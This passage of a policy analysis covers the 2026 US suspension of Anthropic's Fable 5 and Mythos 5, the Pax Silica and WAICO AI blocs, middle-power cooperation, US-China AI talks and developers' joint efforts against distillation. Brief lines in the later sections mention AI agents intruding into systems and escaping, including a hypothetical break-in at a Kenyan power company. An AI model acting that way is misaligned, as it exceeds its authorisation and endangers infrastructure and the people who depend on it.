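Accounts differ on how this came about. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy mentioned the problem during a call about something else, and that officials then sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about other developers' models as well. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. According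 to the Washington Post, the National Security Agency had already been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

On 12 June officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios, at 1 p.m. Washington time they gave the company 90 minutes to comply, citing a national security threat without explaining it. The White House adviser David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed controls after he refused. Anthropic argued that the problem was narrow and that other developers' models could do the same things. The two sides dispute how serious the danger was and how much warning the company had, but both accounts imply that Anthropic kept the model available until the government forced it to stop.

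The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

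Anthropic already banned the use of its products in China, so the order's new restrictions fell mainly on allies, neutral countries and foreigners living in the United States. Britain and Japan, which the Diffusion Rule would have put in the top tier, got no better treatment than anyone else.

The government's reasons remain uncertain. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the letter was not public and that most accounts are second-hand, many from people with something to gain. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group of using the same method as Amazon, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said that officials never raised this suspicion with the company. Others saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied that it was.

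Shamir suggests that the government may have wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were the tool available. If so, the order was not evidence of a plan to weaken America's allies. It should still worry them, because Washington cut them off without intending to.

### Why the order left out other developers

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none exceeded Mythos's level. Any future model at that level would have to go through the government before release.

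Anthropic's tests cast doubt on this explanation. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese Kimi model, could do everything in Amazon's report that had alarmed officials. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, also thought the government had overreacted. Officials could reply that they were worried about what else Mythos could do if its safeguards failed, and the weaker models lacked those abilities.

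The government's treatment of OpenAI's next model makes a purely political explanation less likely. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, and to others in the following weeks. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports both this and the easing of the restrictions on Anthropic. OpenAI had no public quarrel with the administration, yet it faced limits too. Its treatment was gentler, since it could agree to the limits before release and did not have to withdraw a model that customers were already using. One person told Axios that the June order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", and the limits on GPT-5.6 support that description.

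### How access returned

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The permission covered named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The organisations were American companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained blocked.

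On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes him as writing in a letter that exports of either model no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over access for the other American and international organisations in Project Glasswing. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that this was still the case in July. The law no longer required a licence, so the delay must have come from an understanding between Anthropic and the government, or from Anthropic's own caution. A foreign government could not easily challenge either.

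The controls were therefore no longer in force in the autumn, but some of the commitments Anthropic made when they ended had no expiry date. It promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious problems quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Allied governments received no matching right to test the models or to be notified before Washington restricted them again.

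The legal basis for another order is also unsettled. Export rules deal with transfers of an identifiable item, such as a machine or a file, but a foreign customer who queries Fable 5 receives an answer while the model stays on a server. Hoefer warns that a series of individual decisions can come to act like a rule that nobody has formally adopted. Charlie Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". But a company with a newly released model may prefer a quick settlement to a long lawsuit, as Anthropic apparently did.

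### What allied governments did

Many of the measures that seem to be responses to the order began before it. The European Commission presented its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French firm, but such a change takes months to arrange. The merger of Germany's Aleph Alpha with Canada's Cohere, which Shamir cites as an example of middle-power cooperation, had already happened by a week after the order. The table leaves these measures out. "Unclear" means that a response has not been established; it is not evidence that a government did nothing.

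| | Statements | Money or law committed after the order | Joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Commission warned against discrimination between partners | July action plan on AI and cybersecurity, which is not itself a law | Signed the October statement on frontier models |
| France | Presidential candidates called for less dependence on American AI | Unclear | Hosted a G7 summit already planned |
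| United Kingdom | AI minister called AI capability the central question for defence | No frontier AI bill in the September update | Did not sign the October statement |
| Canada | Prime minister reportedly cited the order as a warning | Unclear | Unclear |
| Japan | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| South Korea | Government's response unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The strongest words came from people outside government. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that another candidate, Bruno Retailleau, called it a "wake-up call". As candidates, neither had to fund an alternative. The European Commission's spokesman was more restrained. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate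 across Europe*, he said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the order showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty.

The evidence for Canada is weaker. The State of AI, a news site, reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney cited the order as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, called it "a massive wake-up call", but his company sells an alternative to American models.

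The only new measure in the second column is the EU's July action plan. The German Marshall Fund writes that the plan aims to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models and to create structured ways to get secure access to advanced ones. Seeking structured access is an attempt to get better terms from developers, most of them American. Better evaluation could help Europe build its own models, but it would also help Europe check the models it buys.

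A government could sign the October statement, shown in the third column, because it feared what frontier models could do and still want guaranteed access to them. Signing was not a protest against the June order, which itself controlled a frontier model. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, made a more direct proposal that the EU pool computing power with Australia, Britain, Canada and Singapore. This would have been external balancing, but he was speaking for himself.

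Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. Like many of the governments that complained, they wanted to regain access to the American model.

### Independence or better terms

On one reading, the order pushed allies towards independence. They had long known Washington could cut them off, but now it had, overnight and without consulting them. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab argues that such unilateral control may give the United States more leverage at first but later encourage allies to rely less on American AI. The German researcher Gitta Kutyniok called for an "Airbus moment", meaning large joint investments like those that created Europe's aircraft maker.

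On the other reading, the order showed allies they had no real alternative and made them seek better terms. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot build models to compete with Mythos or Fable. Like Leicht, he would secure access through contracts tied to data centres. He would also back those contracts with credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping, another researcher in Germany, said that Mistral had "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacked the large data centres and power generation new developers would need.

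The 18-day shutdown was too short to justify independence by itself. Suppose a country gets benefits worth 100 a year from the leader's model and would get 80 from the best substitute. Losing the leader's model for 18 days would reduce those benefits by 20 × 18/365, or about 1. With no substitute, the country would lose about 5. Neither loss would justify building a frontier model. A country might build one if it expected a cut-off lasting years, or one during a cyberattack, when even a few days without access could be disastrous. Investment in independence would therefore depend more on the future cut-offs a government feared than on its losses in June.

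Substitutes were also easy to find. Foreigners could still use GPT-5.5, which Shamir considered comparable to Fable 5, and Chinese open-weight models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 did. A company in Berlin or Jakarta could switch to a Chinese model without waiting for a European project. This would make it less dependent on the United States, though not independent. For such a customer, the order may mainly have made hedging more attractive. However, Mythos 5 had no equal at finding flaws in critical software.

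The responses so far fit the second reading somewhat better. The EU's one new measure is meant to secure access, and politicians' demands for independence have not yet led to a joint model or a large new budget. But 18 days was too short for governments to change their budgets, and they had less reason to do so once access was restored. The readings are also compatible, since a European model would help in negotiations, and Shamir recommends pursuing both.

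The comparison with chips shows that allies have a say when Washington needs their cooperation. Washington negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan for months because it needed them to restrict their own companies, but it could switch off Fable 5 without anyone's help. Hosting many data centres would not have protected an ally, because the order applied to an American company and its foreign users wherever the servers were. A host could have threatened to close its data centres to American companies, but that threat is useful only if the host has time to make it before a model goes offline.

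Future budgets would help distinguish between the readings if compared with plans made before 12 June. The sovereignty package had a target of about €422 billion in total investment over ten years, and the Commission had not confirmed how to finance it. If the order pushed Europe towards independence, budgets should show member states committing more than they otherwise would have, and continuing to pay now that Fable 5 is back. Procurement rules would be another sign. The proposals of 3 June would require only about 10% of cloud contracts to meet a strong sovereignty standard. A much higher share in the final law would mean governments were willing to pay more, or accept worse products, to depend less on American suppliers.

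If governments mainly wanted better terms, they would probably instead sign contracts that guarantee notice, equal treatment with American customers or compensation for a cut-off. New data centres alone would not show what governments wanted, since Europe could use them to train its own models or rent them to Anthropic. Knowing who would have first claim on the chips if Washington issued another order would be more informative.

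## The American and Chinese AI blocs and the countries between them

A government that wants a dependable supply of AI can ask the United States for guarantees, turn to China, or try both. Since December 2025, the United States has been building an international AI grouping called Pax Silica, and China has been building one called the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Kazakhstan has joined both, and several other governments want to keep the option of doing so.

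### What Pax Silica's members have agreed

Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington think tank, reports 25 signatories by August 2026, while Brookings counted 24 in September. The European Union joined in late June, after initial opposition from France. The AI Opportunity Statement, a separate document on wider access to AI, has 35 signatories.

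The members of Pax Silica agree to cooperate on everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. They have few legal obligations to one another. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* describes the declaration as an expression of serious intent rather than a treaty. It adds that Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, has endorsed the declaration without signing it.

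Pax Silica members gain mainly from individual deals. The Philippines, for example, expects an industrial hub in New Clark City, north of Manila, but its government still has to develop the site and attract investors.

On 15 November ten members (the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They defined the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect, including any technology whose theft or transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. They also reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their national rules. Five proposed working groups would cover subjects such as supply chains, security and the adoption of AI.

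The San Francisco Declaration provides no money and guarantees no supply of chips or models. It would not protect a signatory from another order like the one that cut off Anthropic's models in June. The signatories did not agree on a name for the technology. The text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, and a footnote explains that some participants take this to mean artificial intelligence.

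### What China offers through WAICO

WAICO is more formal on paper. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a year after China proposed the organisation. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The founders include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also names Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

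The ministry says WAICO's purpose is to promote cooperation and the safe, fair development of AI. It does not mention dues, voting rights or anything a member must give up. The clearest benefit is a voice in setting standards, which Kazakhstan hopes to gain.

More tangible help comes from China directly. Chinese official grants and loans have supported projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to a count by the research group AidData cited in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Nigeria, Zambia and Ghana are among the largest recipients. WAICO was only months old at the time, so much of this support probably came before it existed. At a BRICS summit, Chinese President Xi Jinping also proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the group's members, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence',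 Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

### Exclusive and open membership as wedge strategies

When Pax Silica began, the State Department said it was "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. The department has since told governments that they cannot be trusted partners while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence". China's embassy in Washington, by contrast, said China and the United States should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other".

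Pax Silica's work on supply chains would make sense even if China had no coalition, since members have reason to fear losing access to Chinese minerals. The demand for exclusivity is closer to a wedge strategy, because it is meant to keep countries out of a rival's organisation. It also resembles the exclusive contracts that a dominant seller uses against a newcomer. WAICO's standards become more useful as more countries adopt them, so each country that Washington keeps out makes membership less attractive to the rest.

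But Washington is relying more on threatening countries with exclusion than on rewarding them for staying out of WAICO. If Crawford is right that rewards divide opponents better than threats do, Washington may have chosen the weaker method.

WAICO can divide the American coalition because it is open. A member of Pax Silica can accept China's offer without giving up the American one, unless Washington makes it choose. Kyle Chan of Brookings attributes the two powers' difference in tone to Washington already having a strong network of allies, while Beijing has to court other countries to build an alternative.

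Suppose a country gets benefits worth 10 from Pax Silica and 3 from WAICO. Belonging to both is worth 13 if Washington tolerates it, but 3 if Washington expels the country from Pax Silica. If the chance of expulsion is *p*, joining both is worth 13 − 10*p* on average, compared with 10 for Pax Silica alone. The country should join both if it thinks the chance of expulsion is below 30%.

In general, the highest risk worth taking equals the value of China's offer divided by the value of the American one. If China raised its offer to 6, the country could accept a risk of up to 60%. China could also make the American offer less valuable. If cheap Chinese models reduced the benefits of Pax Silica from 10 to 6, an offer of 3 from WAICO would justify a risk of up to 50%.

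Washington may have good reason to leave "substantively engaging" undefined. Under a precise rule, governments would know exactly how much they could do with China, whereas a vague one may deter cautious governments from doing even that much. But bolder governments will test it, and Washington will then have to carry out or weaken its threat. Expelling a mineral exporter would hurt the supply chains that Pax Silica is supposed to secure.

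Even a fully enforced membership rule would not keep Chinese AI out of these countries, because anyone can download an open-weight model without joining WAICO. Japan, a founder of Pax Silica, will not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications", according to Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto. Chinese developers could therefore keep gaining users even if Washington won the contest over membership.

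The American demand might also discourage middle powers from working with one another. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft rules out combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China, so Brookings thinks the wording could also cover a joint project between, say, Europe and Japan. This is weak evidence that the United States plans to divide its allies, because the draft was undated and Reuters, which reported it on 14 August, could not establish whether the department would send it.

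### Four countries that keep both options

In *Reassessing Hedging* (2015), the political scientists Darren Lim and Zack Cooper define hedging as sending signals that leave it unclear how far a state shares a great power's security interests. A hedging state gives up some of the protection of a clear alignment in return for more freedom. By this definition, a state that buys from both sides is not necessarily hedging. A close American ally can buy Chinese goods without creating doubt about which side it would take in a war.

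A country can also get better terms by leaving its allegiance unclear, since each great power may offer more while it thinks it could still win the country over. But the great powers may hold back their best technology from a country they don't trust.

#### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, visited Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica and was in Shanghai three weeks later to sign the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan hopes to get technology partnerships, manufacturing jobs and a place in the supply chain from the American side. It also signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data centre valley". China offers it a say in WAICO and growing investment, which local officials put at a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

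The United States and China both want Kazakhstan's minerals, and its cheap electricity makes it a good site for data centres. Washington can put pressure on Kazakhstan because it needs chips that require American permission. Kazakhstan also needs investment and trade, which Beijing can use as leverage, and its position between China and Russia makes it risky to offend either. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Business Standard that the country was in a "very precarious spot".

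Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did more than half of Pax Silica's members, including the European Union. Its absence is therefore only weak evidence that Washington is distancing itself from the country, and Washington is not known to have expelled it.

#### Indonesia

Indonesia is a founding member of WAICO and has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration, although Mondaq reports that it appears to have separate arrangements with American entities. The country has nickel, copper and silica sand. Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of its National Economic Council, said Indonesia "should be able to be part of both" and choose the best system.

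Indonesia has therefore not had to give up an American membership, but staying outside may already put it at a disadvantage, because the Philippines and Singapore have signed and it competes with both for investment. If Washington gave the Philippine hub better access to chips or customers, Indonesia might join to keep up with its neighbours. Its rivalry with them would then benefit the United States, although there is no evidence that Washington has planned this.

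#### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia combines American and Chinese technology. In September, its AI startup Humain unveiled a platform built on a Chinese company's open model. The kingdom also has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. The combination gives it powerful hardware and a cheap model that the Chinese developer cannot switch off.

Humain can keep running an open model it has already downloaded even if relations with China deteriorate, but its supply of new chips depends on American licences. Washington could also put pressure on Saudi Arabia by exploiting its rivalry with the United Arab Emirates, which also wants to be the Gulf's leading AI centre and has signed the San Francisco Declaration. Security gives the kingdom another reason to side with Washington, because it relies on American weapons against Iran, a member of WAICO. So far, Saudi Arabia has apparently been able to keep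 both the chips and the model.

#### Singapore

Singapore has the most to lose from being forced to choose between the blocs because it is already well inside the American one. It helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, and Anthropic is opening an office there. Yet it says it is considering joining WAICO, which would give it a say in an organisation that its neighbours Brunei, Indonesia and Vietnam have joined. As a trading centre, it also needs good relations with China.

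If Singapore joined WAICO, it would test the State Department's warning better than Kazakhstan does. Kazakhstan joined both organisations before the warning became public, so Washington can treat it as an exception. Singapore would be joining afterwards, so if Washington did nothing, other members would conclude that they could safely join too.

None of these cases shows a government giving up one side under pressure. But they may be unrepresentative, because all four countries have something the great powers want. Governments with less to offer might have chosen one side without any public dispute.

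### Agreements among middle powers

In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to act together. He argued that countries that negotiate alone with a dominant power end up competing with each other to be the most accommodating, and that they should form different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he wanted democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

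Carney was describing the problem of separate offers, in which each follower has a reason to settle before the others do. A government that has learned of this danger from a speech can still accept a good private offer.

The broadest joint step so far is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway led. The official text, published on 21 September, carries 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission:

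- From Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the European Commission
- From other regions: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

Britain, France, Japan and South Korea are not listed among the text's endorsers, though it stayed open for other leaders to endorse. Accounts of an October statement by 20 countries and the European Union probably refer to this text, since the number of endorsers matches.

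The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing with independent evaluators before they release a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

The call follows the summer's intrusions by AI agents. It is mainly about controlling the technology and is not directed against the United States, which may be why so many governments signed it, including members of Pax Silica and a founder of WAICO. But the signatories also want to avoid widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, and they might disagree if tighter control meant that fewer countries got the best models.

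They committed no money or computing power, and the institution they propose does not exist. The developers they most want to regulate are American and Chinese, so they would need the two governments' help or some way to restrict those companies in their own markets. The European Union could impose such restrictions more easily than Iceland or Kenya, because a developer would lose far more customers by leaving Europe.

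Two-country agreements are easier to reach. Britain and Norway signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (UK Cabinet Office, 2026) on 12 November. Their ministers agreed to explore cooperation on computing infrastructure and military AI, and to share methods for testing advanced systems. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and any cooperation depends on "available resources". It does not pool any chips, but it connects Britain with one of the governments behind the September call.

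In November the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting international rules for military AI and continued dialogue on export controls, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which relays a report by the South China Morning Post. The Netherlands has helped Washington restrict China, but the Dutch minister, Tom Berendsen, opposed an American bill that would tighten limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and said export controls were his own country's decision.

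Larger commitments exist, but they are mostly national or within the European Union. On 30 July the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven AI gigafactories, with up to €10 billion in public funding. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, a project to develop AI for robots and industry. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Neither is yet a joint project of middle powers on different continents, and Noetra still depends on American chips.

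### The case for acting together

Brookings thinks such a project is possible if it stays modest. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, where American companies are less established than in chatbots. Customers in these sectors may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Under this arrangement, which Brookings calls "modular sovereignty", members would pool computing power, major training runs and some research but keep control of how they use the results.

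Governments could pay for much of it as customers. Public authorities in the European Union spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. If they committed 1% of this to the project's products, the contracts would be worth €20 billion a year, twice the public funding in the gigafactory tender. Companies could borrow against guaranteed orders, and governments would be spending money they had already budgeted.

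Reciprocal purchasing would also make it harder for members to leave. A Korean company that could sell to European hospitals only while South Korea contributed would lobby its government to stay. Brookings adds that only members who contribute should have access, and that large decisions should need a supermajority, so that no single member could hold up the rest. Members could still work with American and Chinese companies as long as they did not divert shared assets or weaken the group's security. These terms are much looser than the promise Napoleon's enemies made not to sign a separate peace, but they may be easier to accept.

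Brookings expects Washington to object, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences or pressuring its military allies. It recommends stockpiling chips and diversifying suppliers. Unlike Leicht, it opposes using lithography machines or memory chips as threats, because doing so would provoke the confrontation the project is meant to avoid. That restraint could make it easier for Japan and South Korea to join, but it gives Washington less reason to leave the project alone.

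Sceptics doubt that governments will pay enough or stay together. Brookings itself estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national programmes can plausibly provide only tens of billions. EU members compete over where to put data centres and whose company should lead. Japan and South Korea have their own disputes about trust and sharing technology. An American offer to one of these countries could make these quarrels worse.

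China also competes strongly in the field that Brookings recommends. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 2 million in operation, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan. The proposed customers would have to pay more to avoid Chinese suppliers, and some may decide the extra security isn't worth the price.

A more basic objection is that an industrial project would not replace the best general-purpose models. Leicht and Winter-Levy think alignment with the United States may be vital for countries such as Britain and Germany because it gives them access to data centres and chips. On this view, a joint project could use up money and American goodwill and still leave its members dependent on others for the most important systems. Yet Leicht and Winter-Levy also say these countries' access to advanced AI depends on the "whims of policymakers in Washington and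 Beijing", which is a reason to want an alternative.

Earlier European projects suggest that the form of cooperation matters. In the Airbus project, a company was responsible for delivering aircraft, and customers placed binding orders. Gaia-X, an attempt to create a federated European cloud, had little capital, no one responsible for a product and many participants with different aims. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. So far, most of the middle-power agreements of 2026 look more like Gaia-X. Binding orders with Noetra from a small group of countries would be better evidence of a coalition than another statement with 20 signatures.

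### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. They held a first discussion of it during their trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). When Xi visited the United States later that month, they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would take place in November. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

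It is unclear whether the November round took place. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a speech that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave early that month. He said the dialogue had been established and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He described the warning channel as still being set up.

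President Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent also said the agreement applied to "major" military actions, which leaves open what counts as major. The leaders' discussion of AI does not show that officials held the planned round of talks.

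The talks have not ended the competition. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

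Other countries could benefit from the talks without taking part. If a warning between Washington and Beijing kept either government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a military attack, every country that a war might harm would be safer. Better testing before release would also protect foreign users. Since the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, an agreement between them could reduce these dangers more than a statement by 20 countries that have little computing power.

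The same talks could weaken the other countries' bargaining position. Suppose a country's minerals are worth 10 to Washington and 8 to Beijing. While the two compete, Washington has to offer slightly more than 8 to get them. If the two agreed not to bid against each other, Washington could offer much less. Countries that hedge therefore want the great powers to avoid a crisis but keep competing for their cooperation. The current talks do not appear to limit this competition, and Washington's demand for exclusivity suggests that the two are still competing.

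A wider bargain between the United States and China would matter more for middle powers that want to limit the American lead, because China is the only follower strong enough to make a large difference to a coalition against the United States. If the United States selectively accommodated China with better chips or recognition as an equal until it was satisfied, the other followers would lose their strongest possible partner. The new chip restrictions are evidence against such a bargain for now.

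The talks may also draw attention away from an international institution. Asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese spokesman said that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". China's position is closer to what the September signatories want, although China risks little by supporting an institution that the United States will probably block.

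The proposed incident channel would link only Washington and Beijing. If an American AI agent broke into a Kenyan power company, the announced arrangement would not entitle Kenya to a warning, even if the United States had already told China. Kenya and the other September signatories asked for shared reporting of serious incidents, and the two leading states could grant this without slowing their AI development.

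## Cooperation and rivalry among AI developers

The leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete for the same customers and staff, but they already warn one another about Chinese competitors copying their models through distillation. This copying threatens the lead that all three have over Chinese developers. Their cooperation is unusual because coalitions usually form among followers trying to reduce someone else's lead.

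### Sharing information about distillation

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. They wanted to detect users who distil the companies' models in breach of the terms of service. According to Tech Brew's *AI's biggest rivals unite against China*, the companies rely on those terms because American law does not allow copyright in AI outputs.

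Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most detailed public figures on distillation. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

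The number of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models improved. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* notes that the American companies had not published evidence of how far Chinese progress depends on distillation. Anthropic also has a reason to emphasise the problem, because it supports chip controls and argues that distillation makes them look less effective than they are.

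Much of what is known about the cooperation comes from people Bloomberg did not name. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Anthropic had already written in February that it was giving technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, so Google's part is the least well documented. The claim that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit comes from one unnamed person describing officials' estimates.

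Sharing detections could help a great deal because a distiller needs only one good model to copy. Suppose it tries three developers, each with an 80% chance of detecting it. If they work separately, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If one developer raises its detection rate to 95%, that chance falls only to 39%. If all three block the distiller as soon as any one detects it, the chance that it gets through is less than 1%, because all three would have to miss it. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because a distiller can open new accounts under other names.

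Each developer also has a reason to leave the work to the others. Strict identity checks put off genuine customers, who may move to a competitor with looser ones. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members of the Forum, but not xAI or any startup. If xAI's model were good enough to copy, a distiller could use it instead and avoid the companies that share warnings.

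### What competition law discourages

Competition law makes the companies cautious about sharing information, because information that identifies a distiller can also reveal something about customers or prices. In 2014 the American competition authorities said that sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. But FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) points out that their statement did not cover information that might reveal business details or affect prices. The government proposed a centre through which AI companies could share warnings, but in February 2026 it had no timetable for setting it up.

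The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, has testified that its members were cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. His testimony suggests much less cooperation than the April headlines did. Both accounts can be true if the companies share signs of suspicious activity but decide separately how to respond.

Jointly holding back new models would be legally riskier. If several developers agreed to release them only to trusted customers at first, distillers would have to wait longer to copy them. But courts may treat an agreement among competitors to restrict supply as illegal whatever its purpose. A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays in good faith to address certain security risks, though they would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay. The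 Just Security article is not neutral about this bill, since it comes from an institute that contributed to it. The article also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation, so a change in the law might produce less of it than hoped.

The sharing has not stopped distillation. American developers were still warning officials about it in September, and *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) notes that Chinese developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with the models. Such purchases are harder to detect than large numbers of queries. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated uses of American outputs. This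 evidence cannot show whether the sharing helped, because distillation might have been worse without it.

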